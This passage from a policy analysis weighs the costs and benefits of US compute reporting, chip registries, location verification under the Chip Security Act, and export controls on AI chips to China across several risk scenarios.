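Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which undermines this defence. BIS would have received no notice of those training runs under the 2024 proposal. SB 53 still covers Anthropic if any of its models exceeded that threshold, but the law requires transparency reports only for models above it. Most of the 2026 models may therefore be exempt, depending on how Anthropic counted the operations. This has made little difference so far because Anthropic publishes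 similar information voluntarily.

As hardware gets cheaper, a fixed threshold can also burden harmless models, even while it misses dangerous ones. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. More companies would then be able to afford a run above the threshold, including some whose models are nowhere near the frontier.

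#### Moving the line

Governments could adjust the threshold as technology changes. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let a new official in the Commerce Department change the thresholds by regulation, which is faster than legislation. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions only a power to increase them. Raising the thresholds would spare companies that cross them because hardware is cheaper, but it would widen the gap left by better algorithms.

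Lowering the threshold would close the gap, but many more organizations could have to report. To keep covering models of the same ability for three years, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to about 5 × 10²³. If a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $31 million, a run at the lower threshold costs around $150,000, which many start-ups and universities can afford. If 1,000 of them each spent 333 hours a year on reports, at $200 an hour, the total cost would be $67 million a year. Officials would also have to find the few important reports among a thousand.

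#### Covering companies instead of models

In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, regardless of how much compute each model needs. Governments already regulate banks and insurers this way because their risky products change quickly. A company above the regulatory threshold would have to report on all its development work, even if more efficient algorithms reduced the compute its models needed.

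The right measure of size is harder to choose. Revenue is easy to check, but it misses a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, gives a valuation of $32 billion for Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 to build superintelligence before releasing any other product. The July version of the Act required both revenue and spending for its higher tiers. A "large" developer needed more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, and a "very large" one needed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned nothing would not have counted as large. Development spending alone would be a better measure, since it includes the experiments that produce better algorithms.

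A company test could still miss a small group that builds a dangerous model cheaply. This gap is serious only if small groups can build frontier models, and the leading companies' spending suggests that small groups could not in 2026.

#### Testing what models can do

A trigger based on capability, which is what governments actually care about, would not become outdated in the same way as one based on compute. But a developer can't test a model until it at least partly exists, which leaves less time for a warning, and somebody has to decide which models to test. In its comments to the working group whose report SB 53 draws on, LawAI recommends compute as an initial filter and considers capability tests a promising complement. A compute filter that misses frontier models, as the 10²⁶ threshold did in 2026, would need another trigger beside it.

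#### Reporting the hardware

The 2024 proposal's cluster threshold is more durable than its training threshold because owners of large clusters would have had to report them regardless of which algorithms they ran. The main loophole is the definition of a cluster, since a developer could split its work across several sites, each below the threshold and connected by a slower network.

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill on 7 December 2026 that would require large developers to report how they use their compute. They would publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide it between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. These reports would include research compute, which Tadepalli considers important and which a training threshold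 does not count. The bill would also cap the compute used to build more capable systems, which would be far more expensive than reporting. Publishing the figures would make them available to rivals as well as the state.

### Compute reporting in the four futures

In the **mild future**, the reports cost $6 million to $15 million a year and carry a risk of leaks. The benefits might well outweigh both if officials could share some of the data with electricity planners and economists, but nobody can count on that yet.

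In the **misuse-and-rivalry future**, a government would learn from the reports which companies held models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials could then warn those companies about weak security before a foreign state stole the weights. Reporting would do little to stop criminals, who can use a finished model without training one. It would also miss foreign developers such as DeepSeek, because the 2024 proposal covered only American companies and people in the United States. Reporting would probably do more good than harm, as long as the government stored the data safely.

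Reporting is most useful in the future where alignment is hard and compute is scarce. Six months' notice of a training run would give officials time to ask questions or stop it, and a list of clusters would be the starting point for any later limit on compute. A company might lie to hide a dangerous project, but it could hardly hide a cluster worth billions of dollars for long.

This is also the future in which reporting could backfire. The Commerce Department wanted the information partly to decide whether to stimulate the development of powerful models. Officials who learned that American companies were behind might subsidise them or press them to move faster, when slowing down would be safer. The proposal's stated purpose makes this objection credible, but it is weaker than a similar objection to a measure that takes something from a rival, because a government that wants to race can already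 see how much its companies are spending. Congress could reduce the risk by sending the reports to an agency responsible for safety, such as CAISI.

In the **future where compute no longer constrains developers**, the reports would describe the largest companies accurately but miss some of the most dangerous projects. The money spent on them would be mostly wasted, and officials might feel safer than they were. Including research compute in the reports would make that less likely, because officials could see when a company achieved more with less compute, an early sign that chip rules were becoming less effective.

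A reporting requirement is easy to undo, as the quick end of the 2023 order showed, except that leaked information cannot be recalled. A good explanation for why companies have not set up such a system themselves is that each would reveal its plans to competitors, while everyone would share the benefit of a better-informed government.

Compute reporting is therefore cheap insurance rather than a "no-regrets" policy. In the mild future, and in the one where compute no longer constrains developers, it loses money unless the ordinary uses of the data cover its cost. But the loss is small. The FRONTIER Act counts $1 billion of property damage in one incident as a catastrophe. At $15 million a year, reporting would have to reduce the yearly chance of an incident that size by 1.5 percentage points to break even. For a $100 billion disaster, it would have to reduce the chance by only 0.015 percentage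 points. Someone who thinks such disasters are possible and expects officials to act on a warning has good reason to pay for reporting.

That verdict applies to a narrow requirement that companies with large development budgets report their clusters and total research compute. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations per model would cost about as much, and that threshold already misses some important models.

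## Chip tracking

Compute reports come from the chips' owners, who can leave out a cluster they want to hide. A government can check these reports by tracking the chips themselves. It can keep a registry of who holds each chip, or require technical checks of where the chips are. A registry mostly involves paperwork and inspections. Location checks are harder to design and easier to object to because they depend on software running on the chip.

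### How a registry works

A registry follows each chip in four steps.

1. The chipmaker gives every chip a serial number and records the first buyer.
2. Each company that resells the chip, such as a server manufacturer, reports the next buyer and the address where the chip will run.
3. The owner reports when it moves, sells or scraps the chip.
4. Inspectors visit a sample of sites and compare the serial numbers they find with the records.

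Nvidia already collects some of this information for itself. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power, must name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates them any chips. Nvidia also inspects some customers' sites after delivery.

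A registry can't be used to locate chips that nobody registered. How much this matters depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs. If the world holds 10 million advanced AI chips (an invented number) and training a frontier model takes 10,000 (the lower of Barnett's two figures), a project training such a model would need 0.1% of the world's chips.

| Share of chips on the registry | Chips missing | Training runs they could supply |
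|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 1 |

The missing chips would rarely all belong to one owner, so the last column overstates the danger. Still, a registry that is 99% complete might be enough for customs officers but far too incomplete for a country that suspects its rival of hiding a data centre.

### How a chip proves where it is

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

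Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, a chip connected by fibre is therefore at most

100 × t km

away. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives an answer after 10 milliseconds. The chip is within 1,000 km, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

A smuggler can delay a chip's answer, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the answer arrive early. A fast answer can therefore prove that the chip is near a landmark, but a slow answer does not prove that it is far away. Using several landmarks in different directions narrows down the chip's location.

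Real networks are slower than the formula implies, because cables take detours and routers and the chip itself need time to respond. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A signal covers that distance and returns in a third of a millisecond, so the landmark has to be close and the other delays tiny or well known. An error of 20 miles is small enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but too large to distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Johor Bahru.

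The secret key is the obvious target for a smuggler. Someone who extracted it could load it onto an ordinary computer near the landmark, and that computer would answer while the real chip worked in China. Because every chip has its own key, the smuggler would have to repeat this for each one, so the strength of the check depends on how hard that is. A smuggler could more easily keep the chip offline. The government would then know that the chip had stopped answering, but not where it was or whether it had just broken. If 2% of a million chips stopped answering each year for innocent reasons, officials would have 20,000 false alarms to investigate.

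Neither a registry nor a location check shows what a chip is computing or for whom. A chip at its approved address in Malaysia could be training a dangerous model, or a Chinese company could be renting it over the internet. The Commerce Department addressed the second possibility in November 2026. Faisal reports that overseas data centres now need a licence to provide more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies based in China. A chip's points are its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Officials need customer records as well as chip locations to enforce it.

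### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for tracking is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of it in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. Within a year of becoming law, this version would require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip exported from the United States. The mechanism must reliably show whether somebody has diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Commerce Department could accept:

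- periodic audits at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from an American or otherwise trusted company that it still controls all its chips
- timed signals to a landmark server
- any other method that gives significant confidence

The department could therefore carry out the law without using a signal to check any chip's location. It could also vary the requirements by region and company. The department "may", but is not required to, keep a registry of each exported chip's location and user, and may demand the information it needs to do so. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, where many of the largest clusters are.

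*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises an earlier version of the bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. Rehman has no legal training, but the objections are easy to check against the text. "Periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could prepare for them. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirements, half the time allowed in later versions. Stronger mechanisms might take about four years, since the department has two years to assess them and another two to require them. Rehman also wants the record to be compulsory, because it would help to verify a treaty.

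The committee's vote was 42–0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed adding the bill and two others on chip exports to the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though the negotiators may have changed its terms.

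#### The official cost estimate

The government's share of the cost is small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each. The estimated total, allowing for the time needed to hire them, is $12 million between 2026 and 2031.

The estimate leaves out most of what companies would spend, because exporters of advanced chips already need a licence and the Budget Office does not count a new condition on a licence as a new mandate. It counts only the costs to companies that need no licence but would have to answer requests for information. It expects those costs to stay below $214 million a year, the level at which it must report a large burden on business. Neither figure shows what a location check costs per chip.

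Huizenga's text would eventually provide some of the missing numbers. It requires a cost analysis within 210 days, before the first rules take effect. But the department would have to impose the checks within a year of enactment, and would have two years to estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. That estimate should come first. If a smuggler can disable the check on a $34,000 chip for $50, the check will catch only careless smugglers, however little it costs.

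### What Nvidia can already do

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

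Nvidia's products support Foster. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The tool estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that it is free and open-source and monitors more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the tool, but gave no starting date. In Southeast Asia, joining a monitoring programme had reportedly already become a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

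Tracking therefore appears possible, at least when the customer cooperates. The 100,000 chips show that Fleet Intelligence works at scale, but not that it resists tampering. Customers who install it to manage a data centre have no reason to tamper with it, while smugglers do.

### How much smuggling there is to prevent

The main benefit that supporters claim for chip tracking is catching smugglers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. The total amount smuggled is much less certain, because successful smugglers leave few records.

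Prosecutions give a minimum for the scale of chip smuggling, if the charges are true. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report. At the H100's release price, $2.5 billion would buy about 74,000 chips. The real number was presumably lower, since a server contains other expensive parts and newer chips cost more. But even half of 74,000 would be enough to train a frontier model, by Barnett's figures.

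Estimating total smuggling from such cases requires guessing what share of it prosecutors find. The total is $5 billion if the $2.5 billion represents half of all smuggling over the same period, and $25 billion if it represents a tenth.

Prices are also evidence of smuggling, which is profitable only if Chinese buyers will pay much more than the legal price. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) mentions a markup of $2.8 million, presumably for a system with many chips. A markup that large suggests that the controls make chips scarce in China and that smugglers can afford to spend heavily on defeating a location check.

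A registry would allow a better estimate of how many chips are smuggled. Suppose inspectors chose 1,000 exported chips at random and could not find 30 of them. About 3% of exported chips would be missing, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. Some would be lost or scrapped rather than smuggled, but the range would still be far narrower than one based on court cases. Congress could then decide whether the problem was big enough to justify stronger checks.

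The same audits would deter some smugglers. A company caught with missing chips could lose its future supply, which for a neocloud may matter more than a fine. Serial numbers also reduce Rehman's worry about predictable audits, because an owner could not fill the gaps with borrowed chips. But a smuggler who sets up a shell company for one large purchase does not need future supply, and the chips may be gone before anyone visits. Tracking would probably work better against companies that divert part of their stock than against these shell companies.

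### If export controls ended

Catching smuggled chips is worthwhile only if keeping them out of China is worthwhile, which is a separate dispute. If the United States lifted its export controls, shipping them to China would no longer be illegal, and tracking would need other benefits to justify it.

Chip tracking would still help owners recover stolen chips. The government's share of the cost is ten employees at $2.4 million a year, which is the price of 71 H100s, so recovering 71 a year would cover it. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the thief still gets useful work out of a stolen chip. Tracking also helps companies keep an inventory and notice faulty machines. But owners who want these benefits can already install Nvidia's software for free, so a mandate would add little.

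Supporters also expect tracking to make exports easier. The original bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), raised the prospect of more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. This benefit is real but lasts only while buyers need licences, and it is not assured even now. Huizenga's text calls only for recommendations on looser controls, and the Budget Office expects officials to refuse more licences under the Act.

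The remaining benefit is readiness for an international agreement. Two countries that agreed to limit AI development would each need to know how many chips the other had, whatever their trade policies. Without export controls, this readiness would be almost the only justification for compulsory tracking, and it depends on the hazard being real.

### Starting before an agreement exists

Marsh argues for starting now. An agreement between the United States and China could fail if one side suspects the other of hiding chips or of training forbidden models on declared chips. A registry addresses the first suspicion. For the second, Marsh proposes equipment that would restrict data centres to running approved models. The guest post is not an official position of the AI Futures Project, although most of the project's employees tentatively agree with it.

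The United States could make a first count of chips without China's permission. Marsh believes that American intelligence agencies could identify a high proportion of the world's compute by themselves. Inside the United States, the government could demand the information under the Defense Production Act, and it could later compare its records with a Chinese registry.

Delay makes chips harder to count because the world accumulates more of them and China makes more of its own, which never pass through an American company's records. In a hypothetical case where chipmakers sell 5 million advanced chips this year and sales double each year, a registry that starts three years late would miss 35 million chips. Recording a chip as it leaves the factory takes seconds, while tracing it after two resales may take an investigator weeks.

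Plan A, an agreed slowdown, needs a registry. For the other three, Plans B, C and D, Marsh argues mainly that preparing for a deal does little harm and makes Plan A more likely. If companies race to the end without any agreement, a registry may never earn back its cost. A registry is therefore like insurance, in that it does little harm under any plan and helps a great deal under one.

The two main uses of a registry are also in tension. If American officials use it to punish smugglers, anyone who holds smuggled chips has a strong reason not to register them, but an agreement with China would need those chips to be registered. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, though this would reward people who broke the law, and buyers who expected an amnesty would have less reason to obey the law beforehand.

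### Objections to tracking

#### Security holes

A location check requires software that accepts messages from outside the data centre and answers them. An attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in this software on every chip that runs it. Anyone who broke into the landmark servers could also learn where thousands of chips are.

Defenders can answer that data centres already install software from the chipmaker, and that a program that only signs and returns a number can be very small. Outside experts can look for flaws in Fleet Intelligence because it is open source. Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, physical changes to chips, or anything that meaningfully undermines their security.

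That clause is weaker than a ban, because the Act does not require such features but leaves the department its other powers over exports. Foster also plans to propose a stricter law that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. Whoever controlled those licences, or hacked the system, could stop chips remotely. The security objection would therefore be serious for the stricter law, if it passes, though it is modest for a simple location check.

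A registry adds no software to the chips. If the registry leaked, an enemy would have a list of data centres to attack, but satellites already show the largest ones. The leak would mainly reveal smaller sites and how many chips each buyer purchases.

#### Buyers may turn to other suppliers

Tracking could make American chips less attractive to foreign customers, who may not want a foreign government to know where their computers are. Beijing reacted to the three chip measures in July 2026 by calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That complaint concerned the whole package, including limits on chipmaking equipment, so it shows little about how China would respond to tracking alone.

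Lost sales could easily exceed every other cost. If 10,000 chips a year went unsold at $34,000 each, Nvidia would lose $340 million in revenue, more than 100 times the annual cost of the department's new staff. But while demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell those chips to other buyers. The objection about lost sales will become stronger once supply catches up or a foreign rival offers comparable chips. Huizenga's text provides for this by requiring a yearly review of foreign competitors and allowing the department to waive the rules if they burden American companies too much.

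Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argue that reliable verification would increase sales by speeding up approvals, but they admitted in their letter to Congress that they would profit from the Act. Rudometkin's willingness to adopt the software is better evidence because resellers bear the cost, but it is one reseller's opinion.

#### Surveillance

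A customer who installs Fleet Intelligence to prove where its chips are may share much more than their location, because the tool also monitors the health of the machines. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, advises businesses that rent from neoclouds to find out what data it collects. Nvidia's customer lists raise a similar problem, because a chipmaker that knows each neocloud's customers and decides how many chips the neocloud gets has a great deal of power over it.

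Better design can remove much of this objection. A location check needs only a signed number and a time, and no information about what the chip is doing. Huizenga's text directs the department to allow for countries with strict privacy laws and to protect confidential information when it designs stronger mechanisms. A public registry with legal limits on its use might be less intrusive than the private one Nvidia is assembling, because courts could enforce the limits. But a government could use a full list of chips and owners to take control of the country's compute, so the limits have to bind the government as well as the companies.

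### The five questions for each form of tracking

In the mild future, a registry would have some use for keeping inventory and combating theft, but probably not enough to cover its cost. The premium is small. Even if companies' paperwork brought the total to $20 million a year, the registry would cost $200 million over ten years. Suppose that, in the future where alignment is hard and compute is scarce, ten years of records raised the chance of a workable agreement by one percentage point, and the agreement prevented $1 trillion of damage. The expected benefit in that future would be $10 billion, so the registry would break even if that future had a 2% chance of happening. These figures are invented, but the premium could be several times larger without changing the conclusion for most people who take the hazard seriously.

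A registry is unlikely to make the hazard worse unless it leaks or a government abuses it. It is also easy to undo, since a government can stop collecting records and delete the old ones. Companies have not built a shared registry for the same reason they have not set up compute reporting themselves.

Location checks do worse on almost every question. Owners who benefit from them in the mild future can adopt them without a mandate, so the ordinary benefits of a mandate are close to zero. Calculating the premium requires knowing the cost per chip and the risk of a security hole. Software checks are easier to remove than hardware checks, but a government that has built its export rules around them may be reluctant to remove them.

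| Future | Registry | Location checks on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | A small loss, partly offset by recovered chips and better inventories | A loss of unknown size, because owners who want the checks can already have them |
| Misuse and rivalry | Probably a gain if the records are secure; much of it depends on whether export controls help | A gain if smugglers cannot cheaply defeat the checks and keeping chips from rivals helps; otherwise a loss |
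| Hard alignment, scarce compute | The largest gain, provided that the registry includes chips in the United States and, eventually, in China | A useful supplement to inspections, but only if both sides trust the software |
| Hard alignment, compute no longer a constraint | A small loss, because a dangerous project needs too few chips to stand out | A loss, with security risks for little protection |

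A registry is therefore a low-cost way to reduce risk. The optional registry in the Chip Security Act would offer poor protection against loss of control, because it leaves out chips in the United States, and an agreement between the two main countries would need a count that covers both. Location checks also offer protection, but their cost is unknown. It would be sensible to offer easier licences to customers who accept the checks, and to make them compulsory only after independent engineers have tried to break them.

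## Export controls

Export controls deny a rival access to technology, so they have far greater downsides than a reporting requirement or a registry, and they give China a reason to respond.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Chip controls keep a buyer from getting finished processors. Since 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell China any AI chip above a performance limit. The original limit was 4,800 points on a scale where an H100 scores about 16,000.

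Controls on chipmaking machines keep a country from making such chips itself. The most important machine is the lithography scanner, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon. ASML's best scanners use extreme-ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let the company ship one to China. The next best are deep-ultraviolet immersion scanners, which shine the light through a thin film of water to print finer lines. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer of a chip several times, but each extra exposure takes time and ruins more chips. China can still buy some of these immersion scanners.

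A ban on chips affects AI developers within months, because they constantly need new chips. A ban on chipmaking machines takes years to have an effect, because factories keep using the machines they have. But those machines need spare parts and engineers, so a government can also put pressure on existing factories by restricting maintenance.

### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
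| October 2022 | The Commerce Department requires licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines to make them |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict some machines, and in October the department tightens its chip limits |
| December 2024 | The department adds high-bandwidth memory and more types of machine |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the "diffusion rule", which would limit chip exports to most countries |
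| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| May 2025 | It withdraws the diffusion rule two days before companies have to comply |
| July–August 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy the much faster H200, in return for 25% of the revenue |

Nvidia designed chips to fit each version of the limits. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with a slower link. The department stopped counting link speed in October 2023. Nvidia then produced the H20, which scores only about 2,400 points but reads its memory faster than an H100. Running a finished model, called inference, often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the H20 was far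 more useful for inference than its score suggests. The H200 scores the same as the H100, more than three times the original limit.

The diffusion rule was meant to stop China from getting chips through other countries. It let 18 close allies buy chips with few restrictions but capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. Its withdrawal left the United States without a general limit on how many chips a country such as Malaysia or Thailand could import.

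Congress is now trying to put some of the controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to drop. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had both passed versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

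As Faisal describes it, the Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The Act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would give allies 150 days to align their export controls with America's. Fist and Khan support the Act in their proposals for the Institute for Progress, mainly because it would require controls on immersion scanners throughout China. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened it to allow servicing with American permission.

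The MATCH Act may still be left out of the defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego considers it too broad and expects it to be delayed until 2027 if Congress cannot amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026). The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to try to stop the act. The European Union's trade commissioner had also said that allies should agree on export restrictions.

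### The premium

Nvidia has disclosed some of its losses. When the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had ordered, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. It had designed the H20 for China, so it could not easily sell the stock elsewhere. China, including Hong Kong, had accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in the previous financial year.

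Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to Faisal, but it has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

Lost sales overstate the cost to society when chips are scarce, because other customers can buy the chips. In a hypothetical example, controls cost American chipmakers $20 billion in Chinese sales each year, half of it profit. If other customers bought 80% of the chips at the same price, the lost profit would be $2 billion. If nobody else bought them, it would be $10 billion. The first case is closer to the market of 2026. Fist and colleagues make the same point in favour of controls, arguing that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American organisations.

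In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to earlier export controls. The suppliers' shares lost about $130 billion in total value after the announcements, and their profits, employment and bank loans also fell. At a 5% return, $130 billion is worth $6.5 billion a year. The study covered many technologies besides AI chips, and investors may have overreacted, so these figures give only a rough idea of the scale.

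The MATCH Act could also reduce sales for companies outside the United States. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, which was around €33 billion in 2025, so more than €6 billion a year is at stake. ASML would not lose all of that, because Chinese factories would still buy machines for simpler chips. According to IO+, Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan could lose sales as well.

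China has retaliated by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, a day after the American controls on memory chips, it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in chips and optical equipment. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban would reduce American output by $3.4 billion. In October 2025, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, soon after the United States had extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Both governments then suspended their new rules for a year.

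Enforcement is cheap by comparison. The bureau that administers American export controls on every kind of product had a total budget of about $191 million in 2024.

A premium of $5 billion a year is a reasonable assumption for the calculations that follow, though the true figure could be $2 billion or well over $10 billion. The $5 billion figure is more than 300 times the highest cost estimate for compute reporting and 250 times the assumed cost of a chip registry.

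This estimate of the premium includes only losses to the United States and its allies. If AI turns out to be harmless, Chinese hospitals, universities and companies will also have gone without useful computing for years. Including their losses makes the premium far larger. An American official may leave them out, but then should not describe the result as a benefit to the world.

### The American lead

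Supporters of controls can point to the American lead in AI. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, and credit the machine controls for this gap. American companies have access to about 10 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and American models are about eight months ahead.

The paper cites work not yet published for the tenfold figure. Other estimates are compatible with a big lead but differ on its size. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. The survey covered only a minority of the world's chips and counted them by location, so it missed Chinese use of data centres abroad. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce about 4%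 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, a 25-fold gap, although this compares only one company from each country. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

#### From compute to months

A simple model shows how a lead in chips might become a lead in time. Suppose both countries use the same algorithms, which become g times as efficient each year, and the country with less compute has to wait until it can train the same model with what it has. If its rival has R times as much compute, the delay in years is

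log R / log g.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay with a tenth of the compute | Delay with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

Fist and colleagues suggest that training efficiency may be growing tenfold a year or more. At that rate, having ten times as much compute would give a lead of one year, somewhat more than the eight months they estimate. China could have closed part of the gap by concentrating its chips on a few projects. Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

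Fist and colleagues believe that tighter controls could increase the lead in compute to well over 100 times. They expect this to add "several months" to the lead in models, while the simple model gives another year. Using an industry estimate, they put the gain from stopping distillation at about seven months, and they suggest that all their measures together could bring the lead to over two years. Eight months plus seven is 15, so chip controls, better security and new American data centres would have to add at least nine more. That is possible, but only if several policies succeed at once.

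Chip controls may also make distillation less useful. A small model cannot reproduce everything a much larger one can do, so a company without enough chips to train a large model gains less from distilling one.

### How Chinese companies get American compute

Chinese companies have much more compute than China produces, which suggests how much the controls leak. For every 100 units of compute that American companies have, Chinese companies have about 10. If American companies use most of what the United States produces, China's own factories supplied only one or two of those 10 units, and the other eight or nine must have come from abroad. Some of this is older stock that Chinese companies bought legally, so the present leak could be smaller, but it still appears to matter much more than Chinese production.

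Fist and colleagues identify four ways Chinese developers can get access to powerful chips. The United States has approved sales of some, including the H200. Smugglers bring in restricted ones, though estimates of how many vary widely. Foreign chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung may be making chips for companies that secretly act for Chinese buyers, and the US government has chosen not to enforce the rules against this. Chinese developers can also rent chips through the cloud.

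Chinese laboratories could rent chips they could not buy because the controls applied to shipping a chip, not to using it. A company in Thailand could legally import Nvidia's newest processors and rent them to a laboratory in Beijing. The laboratory could then send its data and programs over the internet and download the finished model without any chip entering China. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model when Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026, on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. The GB300 is a Blackwell system that China could not have bought.

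At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott complained of similar access in Singapore and Malaysia (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia's chief executive maintained that the company had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Even if it had, that would not settle the senators' complaint, because much of the access was legal. The November 2026 licensing rule for overseas data centres blocks some of this access, if officials can identify the real customers.

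Renting out chips through the cloud earns money and, unlike selling them, leaves a government some control over their use. The government can later order the data centre to cut off a customer, but it cannot recall a chip from Shenzhen. However, the customer keeps any model it has already trained, so a cutoff affects only future work.

### How controls could backfire

#### A stronger Chinese chip industry

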